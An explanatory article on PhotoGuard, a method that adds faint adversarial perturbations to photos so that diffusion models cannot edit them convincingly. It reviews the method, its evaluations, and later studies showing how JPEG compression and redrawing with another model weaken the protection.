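# PhotoGuard: altering photos so that AI models cannot edit them convincingly

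## How PhotoGuard protects an image

PhotoGuard is a method of altering a photograph before sharing it, so that later edits by an AI image generator look unrealistic. Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and described it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). The method adds a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a viewer to notice. The researchers call this pattern a perturbation and the process of adding it immunization.

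PhotoGuard protects photos from edits by diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, which can change a photo according to a typed sentence (the prompt). Anyone can download a stranger's picture, describe a new scene and get a realistic fake, without retouching skills or expensive equipment. In *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation* (2023), from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Salman mentions blackmail with altered personal pictures and bullying at school, and points out that the damage has often happened by the time anyone exposes the fake. This is a reason to protect photos before anyone edits them, since detection software and watermarks that label a generator's output can help only once a fake exists.

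PhotoGuard has a narrower aim than the word "immunization" suggests. It aims to make forgery laborious again, now that diffusion models have made it easy. Salman and colleagues concede at the outset that nobody can eliminate forgery, since a manipulator (a person who wants to edit someone's image without consent) can still use Photoshop or build a fake from scratch. PhotoGuard can therefore meet its aim even if a determined forger still succeeds, but it would be a serious objection if an ordinary forger could easily get round the protection.

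The project began after a television interview on 25 October 2022, when Trevor Noah, the host of *The Daily Show*, asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, whether anything could stop AI from leading to a world in which nothing is real. One of the MIT researchers was watching, according to Gizmodo's *Who Is Working to End the Threat of AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2022). The team created its code repository on 3 November, according to the software's index entry on Ecosyste.ms, *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. It posted its first results on Twitter and the lab's blog, using a photo of Noah with the comedian Michael Kosta. Mądry told Gizmodo that PhotoGuard was more a proof of concept than a product. The team released the full paper as a preprint in February 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

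### How a latent diffusion model edits a photo

PhotoGuard targets latent diffusion models, a family of generators that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Salman and colleagues chose this family because all the popular open-source diffusion models of the time belonged to it. They ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

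An edit begins when a neural network called the encoder compresses the photo into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent representation or code. Rombach and colleagues used this step to reduce computation. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people don't perceive, but a diffusion model that works directly on pixels has to process all of it, and the strongest such models took between 150 and 1,000 days of GPU time to train. In Stable Diffusion, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the encoder divides the height and width of the image by eight and keeps four numbers for each remaining position. A photo of 512 × 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is therefore reduced from 786,432 numbers to 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384. That is 48 times fewer, the same ratio that the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*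 (2026) gives for a 256 × 256 image. The later stages get all their information about the photo from this code.

Next the model adds random noise to the code, a little at a time. If z_t is the code after t steps, then

z_{t+1} = a_t · z_t + b_t · η_t

where η_t is fresh Gaussian noise and the fixed numbers a_t and b_t set how much of the old code survives and how much noise enters. After enough steps only noise remains, and pure noise is where the model starts when it generates a picture from nothing. To edit an existing picture, it starts from a noised version of that picture's own code, so that the composition of the photo can carry over into the result.

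A second network then removes the noise step by step. Developers train this network on codes to which they have added a known amount of noise, adjusting it to minimize the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the noise they added. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a mechanism called cross-attention lets each position in the image code draw on the relevant parts of the prompt at every denoising step. Finally, a decoder turns the cleaned code back into pixels in a single pass.

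Used this way, the model redraws the entire image. For example, it can turn a white cow on a beach into a black cow on a similar beach. Inpainting is more selective, and more useful to a manipulator. The user draws a mask that fixes part of the image, and the model regenerates the rest. In the example that Salman and colleagues use throughout, the photo shows two men watching a tennis match. The mask keeps only their heads and the prompt asks for two men in a wedding, so the model generates a new scene around their real faces. Son, Lee and Woo (2024) explain in *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* that the specialised inpainting versions of Stable Diffusion take the mask and the code of the kept region as extra inputs at every denoising step. The kept region therefore influences the whole edit, and a perturbation hidden in it can too.

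### Adversarial examples

PhotoGuard also relies on adversarial examples, which are older than diffusion models. An adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to a person but contains a small change computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. Most early work on them concerned classifiers, which are networks that name what is in a picture.

The standard way of computing the change is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail. (Mądry is also an author of the PhotoGuard paper.) It needs a loss, meaning a number that measures how far the network's output is from the output one wants, and a limit on how much the image may change. PhotoGuard limits the change to each single pixel value. That limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and the condition that no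 value changes by more than ε is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation. One round of the method is

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k − α · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by a fixed step α in the opposite direction. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original photo by more than ε back within that limit. PhotoGuard's formula has a minus sign because the method lowers the loss to get closer to a chosen target. Mądry and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign because they want to raise a classifier's loss on the correct answer.

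There is some evidence that projected gradient descent is hard to beat. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients would do much better. Their networks classified handwritten digits and very small photographs, though, so for diffusion models the result is little more than a reason to try this method first.

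PhotoGuard takes its vocabulary from this literature, so its two protections have the confusing names "encoder attack" and "diffusion attack". Both attack the editing model to benefit the photo's owner.

### The encoder attack

The cheaper protection aims at the first stage of the edit. It looks for a perturbation that makes the encoder produce the code of some other, useless image:

δ_encoder = arg min ‖E(x + δ) − z_targ‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

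Here x is the photo, E is the encoder, and z_targ is the target code, for instance the code of a plain gray image. The expression between the bars is the difference between the code of the immunized photo and the code of the gray one, and the computation makes it as small as the budget allows. It runs as follows:

1. Encode the gray image once, to obtain z_targ.
2. Encode the current version of the photo and compute the squared distance between its code and z_targ.
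3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value one step in the direction that shrinks the distance.
5. Bring back any value that now lies more than ε from the original photo, or outside the range of valid colours, and return to step 2.

Salman and colleagues set ε to 16/255 and the step to 2/255, and ran 200 rounds. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so each one can move by at most 16 levels, two at a time. A value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. If the gradient points the same way in every round, a value with enough room reaches its 16-level limit after eight steps and stays there, but it can move back if changes in neighbouring pixels flip the gradient's sign. They chose 16/255 as large enough to disturb the edit but too small for people to notice.

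The paper's printed algorithm contains an error that remains in the conference version. It builds up δ over the rounds, clips δ to the budget, and then subtracts it from the running image, which already contains the subtractions of earlier rounds. Implemented as printed, it would move a pixel value pushed steadily in one direction by 2 levels, then by 4, 6 and 8 more, leaving it 20 levels from the original after four rounds. Subtracting δ from the original photo instead keeps the total change within the budget.

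The code for the team's public demonstration of the encoder attack, which runs on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, does this correctly. It moves each value against the sign of the gradient and then brings the value back to within ε of the original. Its settings differ a little from the paper's. The budget is about 15 levels, the search starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the unaltered photo as in the printed algorithm, and the step shrinks over the rounds. The demonstration also perturbs only the part of the photo that the inpainting mask keeps. This makes sense when the same person immunizes and edits the photo, but someone who immunizes a holiday picture before posting it does not know which part a manipulator will keep.

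The perturbation works even though it is imperceptible and Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder to discard imperceptible detail. The likely explanation is that the encoder learned in training which details are dispensable in natural photographs, while the gradient search produces a pattern that natural photographs don't contain. The search can also coordinate nearly 800,000 changes of 16 levels, though any one of them would have little effect alone. When Salman and colleagues tried random noise of the same strength, which lacks this coordination, it barely affected the edits. Salman told Gizmodo that higher-resolution images are easier to protect because they have more pixels to adjust. He also said that protecting an image takes a few seconds, which must refer to the encoder attack, since the other attack takes much longer.

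The encoder attack is limited because it measures success by comparing codes at the end of the first stage, before the model uses the prompt. The denoising network then receives a misleading code but an intact prompt, which it can still follow. In the tennis example, the edited picture has visible flaws that give it away as a fake, but it still shows two men in wedding suits, which is part of what the manipulator asked for.

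### The diffusion attack

The costlier protection closes that gap by measuring success at the very end. Its formula looks almost the same:

δ_diffusion = arg min ‖f(x + δ) − x_targ‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the diffusion attack, f stands for the whole editing process, from encoding through denoising under the prompt to decoding. The target, x_targ, is an actual image, such as a gray rectangle or random noise. The computation searches for faint changes to the photo that would make the finished edit resemble that target.

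This is why the diffusion attack can make the model ignore the prompt as well as the photo. If a wedding suit appears in the output, the output differs from gray, the loss goes up, and the next round adjusts the perturbation to suppress the suit. The encoder attack can't respond to the suit in this way, because it computes its loss at the first stage, before a suit could appear. In the tennis example, the picture edited after the diffusion attack shows no wedding suits. The README, the guide that accompanies the team's code, recommends the diffusion attack especially against inpainting.

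Finding the gradient takes memory. The computer runs f forwards, stores the intermediate results of every layer, and then works back through them to calculate how each pixel value affected the outcome, a procedure called backpropagation. The encoder attack needs one pass through one network. The diffusion attack needs a pass through the large denoising network for every denoising step, and the edits in the paper used 100 steps. Because the computer stores the results of every step, Salman and colleagues ran out of memory even on their largest processor, an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB.

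To get around this, Salman and colleagues backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. Son and colleagues, who developed a competing method, put the number at four, whereas a reasonable picture normally takes 20 to 50. Four steps give a rough version of the edit, and the hope is that a perturbation pushing this version towards gray will do the same to the full one. Salman and colleagues report that the shortcut still yields effective perturbations, and in their experiments the diffusion attack disrupted edits more than the encoder attack did. Even with the shortcut, Son and colleagues measured 25 GB of graphics memory and 19 minutes for a single image, which they consider beyond an average consumer's budget. At that rate, protecting 200 photos would take about two and a half days.

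In the formula, f depends only on the photo, but an inpainting run also needs a prompt, a mask and a random starting point. Whoever computes the perturbation has to choose these before any manipulator does, and the manipulator's choices may be quite different.

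## Experiments on the model the protection was made for

Salman and colleagues tested PhotoGuard under favourable conditions. They immunized photos against Stable Diffusion v1.5 and edited them with the same model. For each photo and prompt, they also searched for a random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected photo, then reused it on the immunized copy.

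### The 2023 results

The test consisted of 60 edits with a variety of photos and prompts. The researchers compared edits of immunized photos with edits of the same photos left unprotected. Since any change to a photo changes the edit a little, they also edited photos with random noise as strong as the perturbation, as a baseline.

Three of their scores recur throughout the later literature. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel. If MSE is the average squared difference between their pixel values and MAX is the highest possible value, then

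PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(MAX / √MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the images are more alike. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images, and according to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) it has become a standard tool for judging image generators. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers. FID then treats each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points, with a centre (μ or ν) and a spread (the covariance matrix A or B):

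FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^½)

The first term is the distance between the two centres and the second is the mismatch between the spreads. Identical sets score 0.

| Added to the photo | FID | SSIM | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.91 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.58 |

Both attacks changed the edits much more than noise did, and the diffusion attack changed them most. In pixel values, the PSNR figures correspond to a typical difference of about 28 levels out of 255 for noise, 46 for the encoder attack and 53 for the diffusion attack. The order is the same on eight other scores, though the two attacks are close on several of them. SSIM varied by about 0.1 between edits, but if the 60 edits were independent, each average is uncertain by only about 0.01.

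Salman and colleagues also measured how closely the edited images matched their prompts. They used CLIP, a network that represents images and sentences in the same numerical form so that they can be compared. The similarity fell after the diffusion attack, as expected if the model was ignoring the prompt.

The FID figures are the least reliable. FID's creators advise using more than 2,048 images, according to *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance* (2020), and 60 is far too few to estimate the spread of the image features that FID compares. Small samples also inflate FID. In *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated medical images, the average FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3 as the sample grew twentyfold, with the same data and generator.

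FID is "far from zero" for both attacks, as Salman and colleagues point out, but it is also far from zero for random noise, which barely affects the edits, so only the gap between the attacks and the noise counts as evidence. Even a gap can mislead, because Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, found that FID's bias differs between generators and can reverse their ranking. SSIM and PSNR remove this doubt here, because they compare edits pair by pair, which avoids the bias, and they rank the attacks in the same order as FID.

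Reusing the seed ensures that the perturbation, not a different random start, caused the change. But the researchers picked the seed because it worked well on the unprotected photo, so almost any disturbance was likely to make the edit worse.

A real manipulator would also try again. If, for example, only one in twenty edits of an immunized photo looks convincing and the attempts are independent, someone who makes twenty attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one convincing fake. The 2023 test used only one seed per photo, so it doesn't establish the real success rate.

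### Whether a different edit is a failed edit

All the scores in the table measure how much one edit differs from another, which isn't what a manipulator cares about. There are many ways to carry out a prompt, so an edit can differ from the reference and still be exactly what the manipulator wanted.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, give an example in which the prompt is to make a woman a witch. The edit of the unprotected photo gives her heavy witch make-up. After the diffusion attack, the edit gives her a pointed hat instead, so the picture is different but she is still a witch. This second edit has a PSNR of 14.50 against the reference, close to the averages that Salman and colleagues reported for their two attacks. One example can't establish how often the scores are misleading, but it shows that a PSNR of 14 does not prove the photo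 was protected. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) still treats a large deviation from the unprotected edit as a successful defence.

CLIP only partly solves the problem. Dong and colleagues found a case where CLIP rated an unedited photo as a better match for a description that included a crown than the correctly edited photo, which had the crown in it. They propose counting an immunization as successful if the edit fails to carry out the prompt or has obvious visual damage, as judged by AI models that can interpret images.

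Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, applied this standard to 500 images and two newer editing models, Stable Diffusion 3 and InstructPix2Pix, which follow written instructions and need no mask. They tested with seeds not used to compute the perturbations and required two AI judges to agree. Their method succeeded on 90% of edits with Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% with InstructPix2Pix, more than either PhotoGuard attack or any other method they tested. High success rates are therefore possible under a stricter definition, at least when the editing model is the one the protection was made for.

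### Edits that follow the prompt more closely

PhotoGuard appears to do much worse in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?*, a study presented at the 2025 IEEE International Conference on Image Processing. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) applied PhotoGuard to Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photos, then edited each photo and its protected copy with Stable Diffusion v1.5, using five fixed seeds.

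An AI model wrote two prompts for each photo, one close to the caption and one far from it. For a photo of a girl in a pink dress entering a wooden cabin, the close prompt asked for a boy in a blue shirt entering a brick house. The far prompt asked for two cats on a couch. Tang and colleagues scored the match between edit and prompt with two measures, CLIP-S and PAC-S++, and counted how often the protected photo did at least as well as the unprotected one:

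| Type of edit | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| Close prompt | 54% | 62% |
| Far prompt | 62% | 68% |
| Change of artistic style | 78% | 68% |

The last row comes from a separate set of about 1,000 photos, which they had the model redo in seven styles, including Cubism and Baroque. They also tested two tools for protecting artworks, Mist and Glaze, on paintings and got 54% to 57%.

If protection made no difference to prompt-following, these figures would be around 50%. So 54% is hardly an improvement for the manipulator, while 78% clearly is. A method meant to ruin edits should bring the figures below 50%.

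Tang and colleagues attribute the result to how diffusion models treat noise. The denoising network replaces noisy areas with new content, guided by the prompt, and leaves clean areas largely alone. A perturbation makes the photo's code noisier at every step, so the prompt has more influence on the edit. As a check, they replaced PhotoGuard's pattern with weak random noise, and the edited images again matched the prompt better.

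This seems to contradict the fall in CLIP similarity that Salman and colleagues measured. However, Tang and colleagues had the model redraw the whole picture, whereas "editing" in the 2023 paper meant keeping one region and inpainting the rest. In a redrawn picture, a better match with the prompt may even mean that the protection worked. If the perturbation hides the photo's content from the model, the model has to rely mostly on the prompt, and the score rises. It may then produce an excellent picture of two cats on a couch, but a manipulator could have generated one without the photo. Tang and colleagues say that a useful edit has to share some content with the original, but neither of their scores measures this. They also report that the generated images were about as good in quality as the original photos, but they give a single average for protected and unprotected photos.

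A later inpainting experiment helps reconcile the two results. Ozden, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *DiffVax*, measured CLIP similarity on 75 photos of people and got 31.6 after random noise, 30.9 after the encoder attack and 29.3 after the diffusion attack. The encoder attack therefore has little effect on prompt-following, as Salman and colleagues expected, while the diffusion attack reduces it somewhat. The 2025 study is good evidence that immunization does not generally stop a model from carrying out a prompt. It is much weaker evidence about whether a manipulator can put a particular person's face into a convincing new scene.

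### When the manipulator draws a different mask

For that kind of forgery, the protection depends heavily on the mask, because only the perturbation inside the kept region can disturb the edit. A manipulator who keeps only the face removes the perturbation the defender added to the shoulders and background.

*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to measure this. It has 42 images: 32 celebrity portraits, five animals and five objects. Each comes with five masks and ten prompts, which makes 2,100 edits. A segmentation program drew one mask per image, and the researchers drew the other four by hand with a round brush or simple shapes. They computed the perturbations for the automatic mask only, then edited the images with all five masks.

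With the expected mask, PhotoGuard lowered CLIP similarity from 30.15 to 27.89. With the other masks, the drop was only from 30.72 to 30.30, less than a fifth as large. PhotoGuard's effect on two other scores for prompt-following and image quality shrank by around 70% and 75%. The PSNR rose only from 12.87 to 14.53, so by the 2023 standard the photos would still have seemed well protected, even though the model followed the prompts almost as well as it did on unprotected photos.

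Not knowing the prompt in advance appears to be less of a problem. Choi and colleagues left the prompt empty when they computed the perturbations, and PhotoGuard still worked with the expected mask. Gu and colleagues tested their method on instructions it had not been optimized for, and its success rates fell only from 90% to 85% and from 94% to 91%.

DiffusionGuard, Choi and colleagues' method, randomly varies the mask while computing the perturbation, always shrinking the mask slightly, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one outline. It also concentrates on the first denoising step, because inpainting models, unlike ordinary diffusion models, already produce details such as facial features in that step. With unfamiliar masks, it lowered CLIP similarity by 1.67, four times as much as PhotoGuard did, but less than half as much as DiffusionGuard did with the expected mask.

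The researchers also ran a survey in which five people looked at each of the 2,100 pairs of edits and picked the better one, judging both its quality and its match with the prompt. A protection won when its edit was judged worse, and DiffusionGuard's win rate was about 17 percentage points higher than PhotoGuard's. Because the raters only compared one protection with the other, the survey didn't measure how many of the edits would have fooled anyone.

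Choi and colleagues gave every method 90 seconds of computing time per image, which favors methods that need less computation than PhotoGuard. PhotoGuard was still improving with the expected mask, where its CLIP similarity fell from 28.50 to 27.89 over the last 45 seconds. With unfamiliar masks, it fell by only 0.13 in the same time. More time would probably have narrowed the gap on the expected mask, but it would not have fixed PhotoGuard's weakness against unfamiliar masks.

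### The cost of immunizing a photo

Ozden and colleagues state that PhotoGuard needs over 10 minutes and at least 15 GB of memory per image. Their own measurements show that these figures apply to the diffusion attack, while the encoder attack took about three and a half minutes.

| Method | Time per photo | Memory (MiB) | PSNR (dB) | Average rank by viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | not given | not given | 16.40 | 3.74 |
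| Encoder attack | 207 s | 9,548 | 15.63 | 3.33 |
| Diffusion attack | 912 s | 15,114 | 14.92 | 2.63 |
| DiffusionGuard | 131 s | 6,750 | 14.71 | not tested |
| DiffVax | 0.07 s | 5,648 | 14.32 | 1.64 |

Such figures depend heavily on the hardware and the settings. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports 8 seconds for the encoder attack and 212 seconds for the diffusion attack, which needed about 31 GB of memory. Without a graphics processor, they took over 5 minutes and 45 minutes, respectively. The encoder attack would be practical for an individual with a few photos, but for a platform that receives millions of photos a day it would be impractical, and the diffusion attack even more so.

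DiffVax avoids searching for a new perturbation for every photo. Ozden and colleagues trained a network on 800 photos of people to produce the perturbation directly. In each round of training, the network adds a pattern to the kept region and Stable Diffusion edits the result. The training penalizes the visibility of the pattern and any regenerated area that isn't plain black. After 22 hours of training on an A100 processor, the network could immunize a new photo in a single pass.

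That is about 13,000 times faster than the diffusion attack. The paper's abstract claims a speed-up of 250,000 times, which is closer to the ratio in its video test, 64 hours against 0.74 seconds. Training takes about as long as protecting 87 photos with the diffusion attack, so it saves time overall for anyone with more photos than that to protect.

DiffVax's speed doesn't seem to weaken its protection. On photos outside the network's training data, it had the lowest PSNR and reduced CLIP similarity to 24.2, five points lower than the diffusion attack did. Its pattern was also fainter than PhotoGuard's.

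The last column of the table comes closest to testing whether ordinary people can see PhotoGuard's effect. Ozden and colleagues asked 67 participants to rank five edits of the same photo from 1 (matched the prompt least) to 5 (matched it best). The fifth edit was of the unprotected photo. Since the five ranks add up to 15, its average must have been about 3.66 if no one gave ties. So viewers saw practically no difference between random noise and no protection, and the encoder attack was only slightly better. The diffusion attack made a clear difference. The study was small, with 20 sets of pictures, but it suggests that the encoder attack, the version of PhotoGuard people could most easily run, does rather little against inpainting.

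DiffVax works better than PhotoGuard against unexpected masks, but it too can fail if the defender protects the whole body and the manipulator keeps only a small area, such as the face. It also works less well on scenes with many small objects, and it sometimes leaves visible marks on smooth surfaces. Ozden and colleagues describe the network as mainly specific to one editing model, so a new model would probably require retraining it.

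## Experiments with processed images and other models

Photos often change after their owners save them, because websites shrink and compress them and people crop them or take screenshots. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that cropping, filtering or rotating an immunized photo might defeat the protection. They hoped to solve this with more robust perturbations, since researchers had long known how to make adversarial examples that survive such changes. The usual technique is to apply random changes to the image in every round of the computation, so that the search favours perturbations that still work afterwards.

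### JPEG compression

Two months after the preprint, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) reported in *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* that JPEG compression can defeat the immunization. They immunized a photo of a dog in the grass with the encoder attack and prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 to add heavy rain and mud. The edited image no longer showed the original dog, and a front paw blended into something like foam. When they compressed the immunized photo as a JPEG first, the edit looked much like an edit of the unprotected photo. Compression also restored realistic clothing and backgrounds in edits of photos immunized with the diffusion attack, although that attack withstood slightly more compression.

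Most of the changes that Salman and colleagues had worried about did less damage to the protection. Rotating or flipping the photo didn't restore editing, probably because the encoder processes the altered photo similarly. Blurring mostly failed too, since it destroyed the photo's content along with the pattern. JPEG compression suits a manipulator's needs because it discards fine detail but keeps the content recognisable.

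The evidence consisted of example images, with no scores and no count of how often compression worked. The researchers also used the settings in PhotoGuard's code repository, where the encoder attack runs for 40 rounds instead of the paper's 200, so the paper's own perturbations might have survived compression better. Still, the result is a problem for a method meant to make forgery harder, because compressing a photo takes almost no effort and a manipulator may do it by accident, for instance by saving a screenshot.

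### Why the manipulator moves last

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues say that one could compute a perturbation that survives JPEG compression. They doubt that this would solve the problem, because the manipulator could then try something else.

In most research on adversarial examples, the person making the perturbation moves last. If a company puts a JPEG filter in front of its image classifier, an attacker can study the filter and compute a new perturbation that gets through, so such filters have a poor record as defences. They may still work against PhotoGuard, because the owner of a published photo moves first. The owner chooses one perturbation and can't change it in copies that other people have already downloaded, while the manipulator can try every tool that exists now or appears later.

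The argument comes from a paper on facial recognition, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied LowKey and Fawkes, the latter downloaded over 500,000 times. Both programs alter people's photos so that a recognition model trained on them will later fail to identify those people. The researchers found that a company didn't need to work out how the programs operated. It could keep the photos it had collected and wait for better computer vision to nullify the protection. They concluded that there can be no arms race, because the photos' owners can't update the protection on copies the company already has.

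This is a strong argument against permanent protection, but even two years of protection can be worth having. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that a person can still see what an immunized photo shows, so some process for recovering its content must exist. That is true, but it doesn't show that the process is easy, and PhotoGuard only aims to make forgery harder. How much protection it gives therefore depends on how easily people can remove the pattern with the tools they have.

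### Redrawing a photo with another model

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed measurements in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*. They used the 2,100 inpainting tasks of the DiffusionGuard benchmark and six protections, including PhotoGuard's encoder attack, all computed against Stable Diffusion v1.5. They then tried several kinds of purification, meaning processing that weakens or removes a perturbation, and compared the resulting edits with edits of the unprotected photos.

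Their most effective purifier, EditorClean, has a different generative model redraw the photo before anyone edits it. Across the six protections, it raised the PSNR of the edits by about 3 to 6 dB and cut the FID by about 50% to 70%. These are the results for PhotoGuard when Stable Diffusion v1.5 did the editing:

| Photo and processing before the edit | PSNR (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Immunized, no processing | 14.66 | 69.90 |
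| Immunized, JPEG compression | 16.39 | 47.40 |
| Immunized, encoder retrained to ignore noise | 16.88 | 33.72 |
| Immunized, redrawn by EditorClean | 17.52 | 33.87 |
| Unprotected, redrawn by EditorClean | 19.58 | 19.30 |

EditorClean was slightly less effective against PhotoGuard than the headline figures, raising PSNR by 2.9 dB and lowering FID by 52%. Redrawing changes even an unprotected photo, so the last row shows roughly the most that EditorClean could achieve. By that standard, it undid a little under 60% of PhotoGuard's effect on PSNR, and about three quarters when the researchers adjusted it to PhotoGuard's relatively strong pattern. A smaller perturbation budget makes the pattern less visible but also easier to remove. When the researchers halved the budget, the edits reached a PSNR of 19.38 dB, so almost none of the protection remained.

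The JPEG row supports the 2023 examples with a much larger test, but it also shows that compression only partly restores editing.

A rise in PSNR after purification is better evidence than a low PSNR alone, because it means the manipulator's edit is closer to the one the unprotected photo would have given. ImageReward, a score trained on human preferences, also rose after EditorClean, from −0.25 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 for unprotected photos redrawn in the same way.

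Redrawing works because PhotoGuard's pattern exploits the peculiarities of one encoder. A sufficiently different model doesn't share them, so it encodes the photo correctly, with a little added noise, and generates a new image from that encoding. Because the model was trained on ordinary photos, it fills in ordinary skin, fur or grass and is unlikely to reproduce the noise.

Zhao and colleagues contrast this with image classification. If an adversarial example fails to fool a second classifier, the picture stays the same and can still fool the first. But when a perturbation fails to transfer to a second generative model, that model may produce a clean copy, which even Stable Diffusion v1.5, the model the protection was made for, can then edit normally. A manipulator may remove the protection without knowing it was there, by making a first edit in a different program.

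The second model has to be different enough from the first. Without purification, PhotoGuard disrupted edits by Stable Diffusion v2.0 about as much as edits by v1.5, with a PSNR of 14.20. But purification can also work when the protection is made for a newer model. Zhao and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard against Step1X-Edit, a newer editing model with a different architecture. EditorClean, which uses another model of that newer type, still cut the FID from 118 to 57.

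Redrawing also needs little computing power. EditorClean took about four hours to train and then about a minute per photo on a single consumer graphics card. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…* that general-purpose image models could remove several other protections without special training, though PhotoGuard was not among their eight case studies.

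### Making the pattern harder to remove

One response is to make the perturbation look more like part of the photo. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) observed in *BlurGuard* that a pattern invisible to people can still stand out in an image's frequency spectrum. Frequency means how quickly brightness changes across the image, so a clear sky is mostly low frequency, while hair has a lot of high frequency. In natural photos, power falls steadily as frequency rises. PhotoGuard's pattern adds too much power at high frequencies, and many purifiers remove high-frequency detail.

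BlurGuard blurs the perturbation before adding it to the photo:

x̂ = x + Σ_r M_r ⊙ G(δ; σ_r)

Here x̂ is the immunized photo, M_r is a mask that selects one region of it, such as the sky or an animal, and G blurs the perturbation δ in that region by an amount σ_r. Blurring an immunized photo afterwards damages the photo as well, but blurring only the perturbation leaves the photo's own detail intact. To choose the amounts of blur, the method minimizes

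L_freq = max_b | log( P̂_b / P_b ) |

where P_b and P̂_b are the power in frequency band b before and after immunization. The penalty depends on whichever band has changed most, so the pattern can't hide a large excess in one band behind good matches in the others. With the blur settled, the method computes the perturbation itself by minimizing PhotoGuard's encoder loss plus ten times this penalty.

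Kim and colleagues tested the protection against seven purification methods and, for each photo, counted only the method that weakened it most. This is sensible because a manipulator can try several methods and keep the best picture. On 80 photos that Stable Diffusion v1.4 redrew, PhotoGuard's FID fell from 202.0 before purification to 92.2 after it, while BlurGuard's fell from 116.2 to 107.9. By this measure, BlurGuard kept 93% of its effect and PhotoGuard kept 46%.

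The percentages make BlurGuard look better than it is because its effect was much smaller to begin with. The owner cares about the protection left at the end. BlurGuard's final score was only 17% ahead, and that score is unreliable for a sample of 80 photos. It did better on inpainting, with a final FID of 162.9 against 131.9 and an SSIM of 0.64 against 0.69 (lower SSIM means more disruption). When the researchers tested perturbations made for Stable Diffusion v1.4 on FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model, the advantage nearly disappeared (74.3 against 72.6).

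BlurGuard also has to withstand methods developed after it. It did well against seven methods that existed in 2025, but EditorClean came later, and Zhao and colleagues didn't include BlurGuard among the six protections they tested.

### Routine processing and repeated edits

Tang and Bharati (2026) are more optimistic in *PREEMPT*, concluding that compression, blurring, cropping and similar processing generally don't defeat existing protections. Both had worked on the 2025 study of Flickr8k photos, which found that protection often failed to stop a model from following a prompt.

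Their main evidence for this is indirect. They used recognition networks to score how similar two images are in content, for example whether two faces belong to the same person. An immunized PhotoGuard image scored 0.900 against the clean original, 0.890 to 0.895 after JPEG compression, and 0.856 after cropping. These scores appear to compare the photos themselves, without any AI editing. Some of the pattern probably survived compression, because otherwise the score should have risen towards the 0.98 or so that compressed unprotected photos received. But the scores don't show whether an editing model would still fail on the compressed photo.

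Another test involved editing the photos without processing them first. After one edit with InstructPix2Pix, unprotected photos had a similarity of 0.729 to the original, compared with 0.453 for photos protected by PhotoGuard. This measure is more relevant than PSNR because a fake is of little use to a manipulator if the victim's face is unrecognisable. However, the average also includes artworks and objects.

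Tang and Bharati then applied four edits in a row. Some chains repeated one kind of AI edit, and others mixed AI edits with routine processing. They tracked the "protection survival ratio", which is the similarity after d edits divided by the similarity before any edit:

S̃(d) = S(d) / S(0)

The ratio fell with each edit, and they interpret this as protection wearing off. That seems backwards for PhotoGuard, because its protection is supposed to lower similarity after an edit, and their own table of single edits treats lower scores as better. Unprotected photos also become less like the original, with similarity falling to about 0.49 after four edits of the same kind and 0.64 in the mixed chains.

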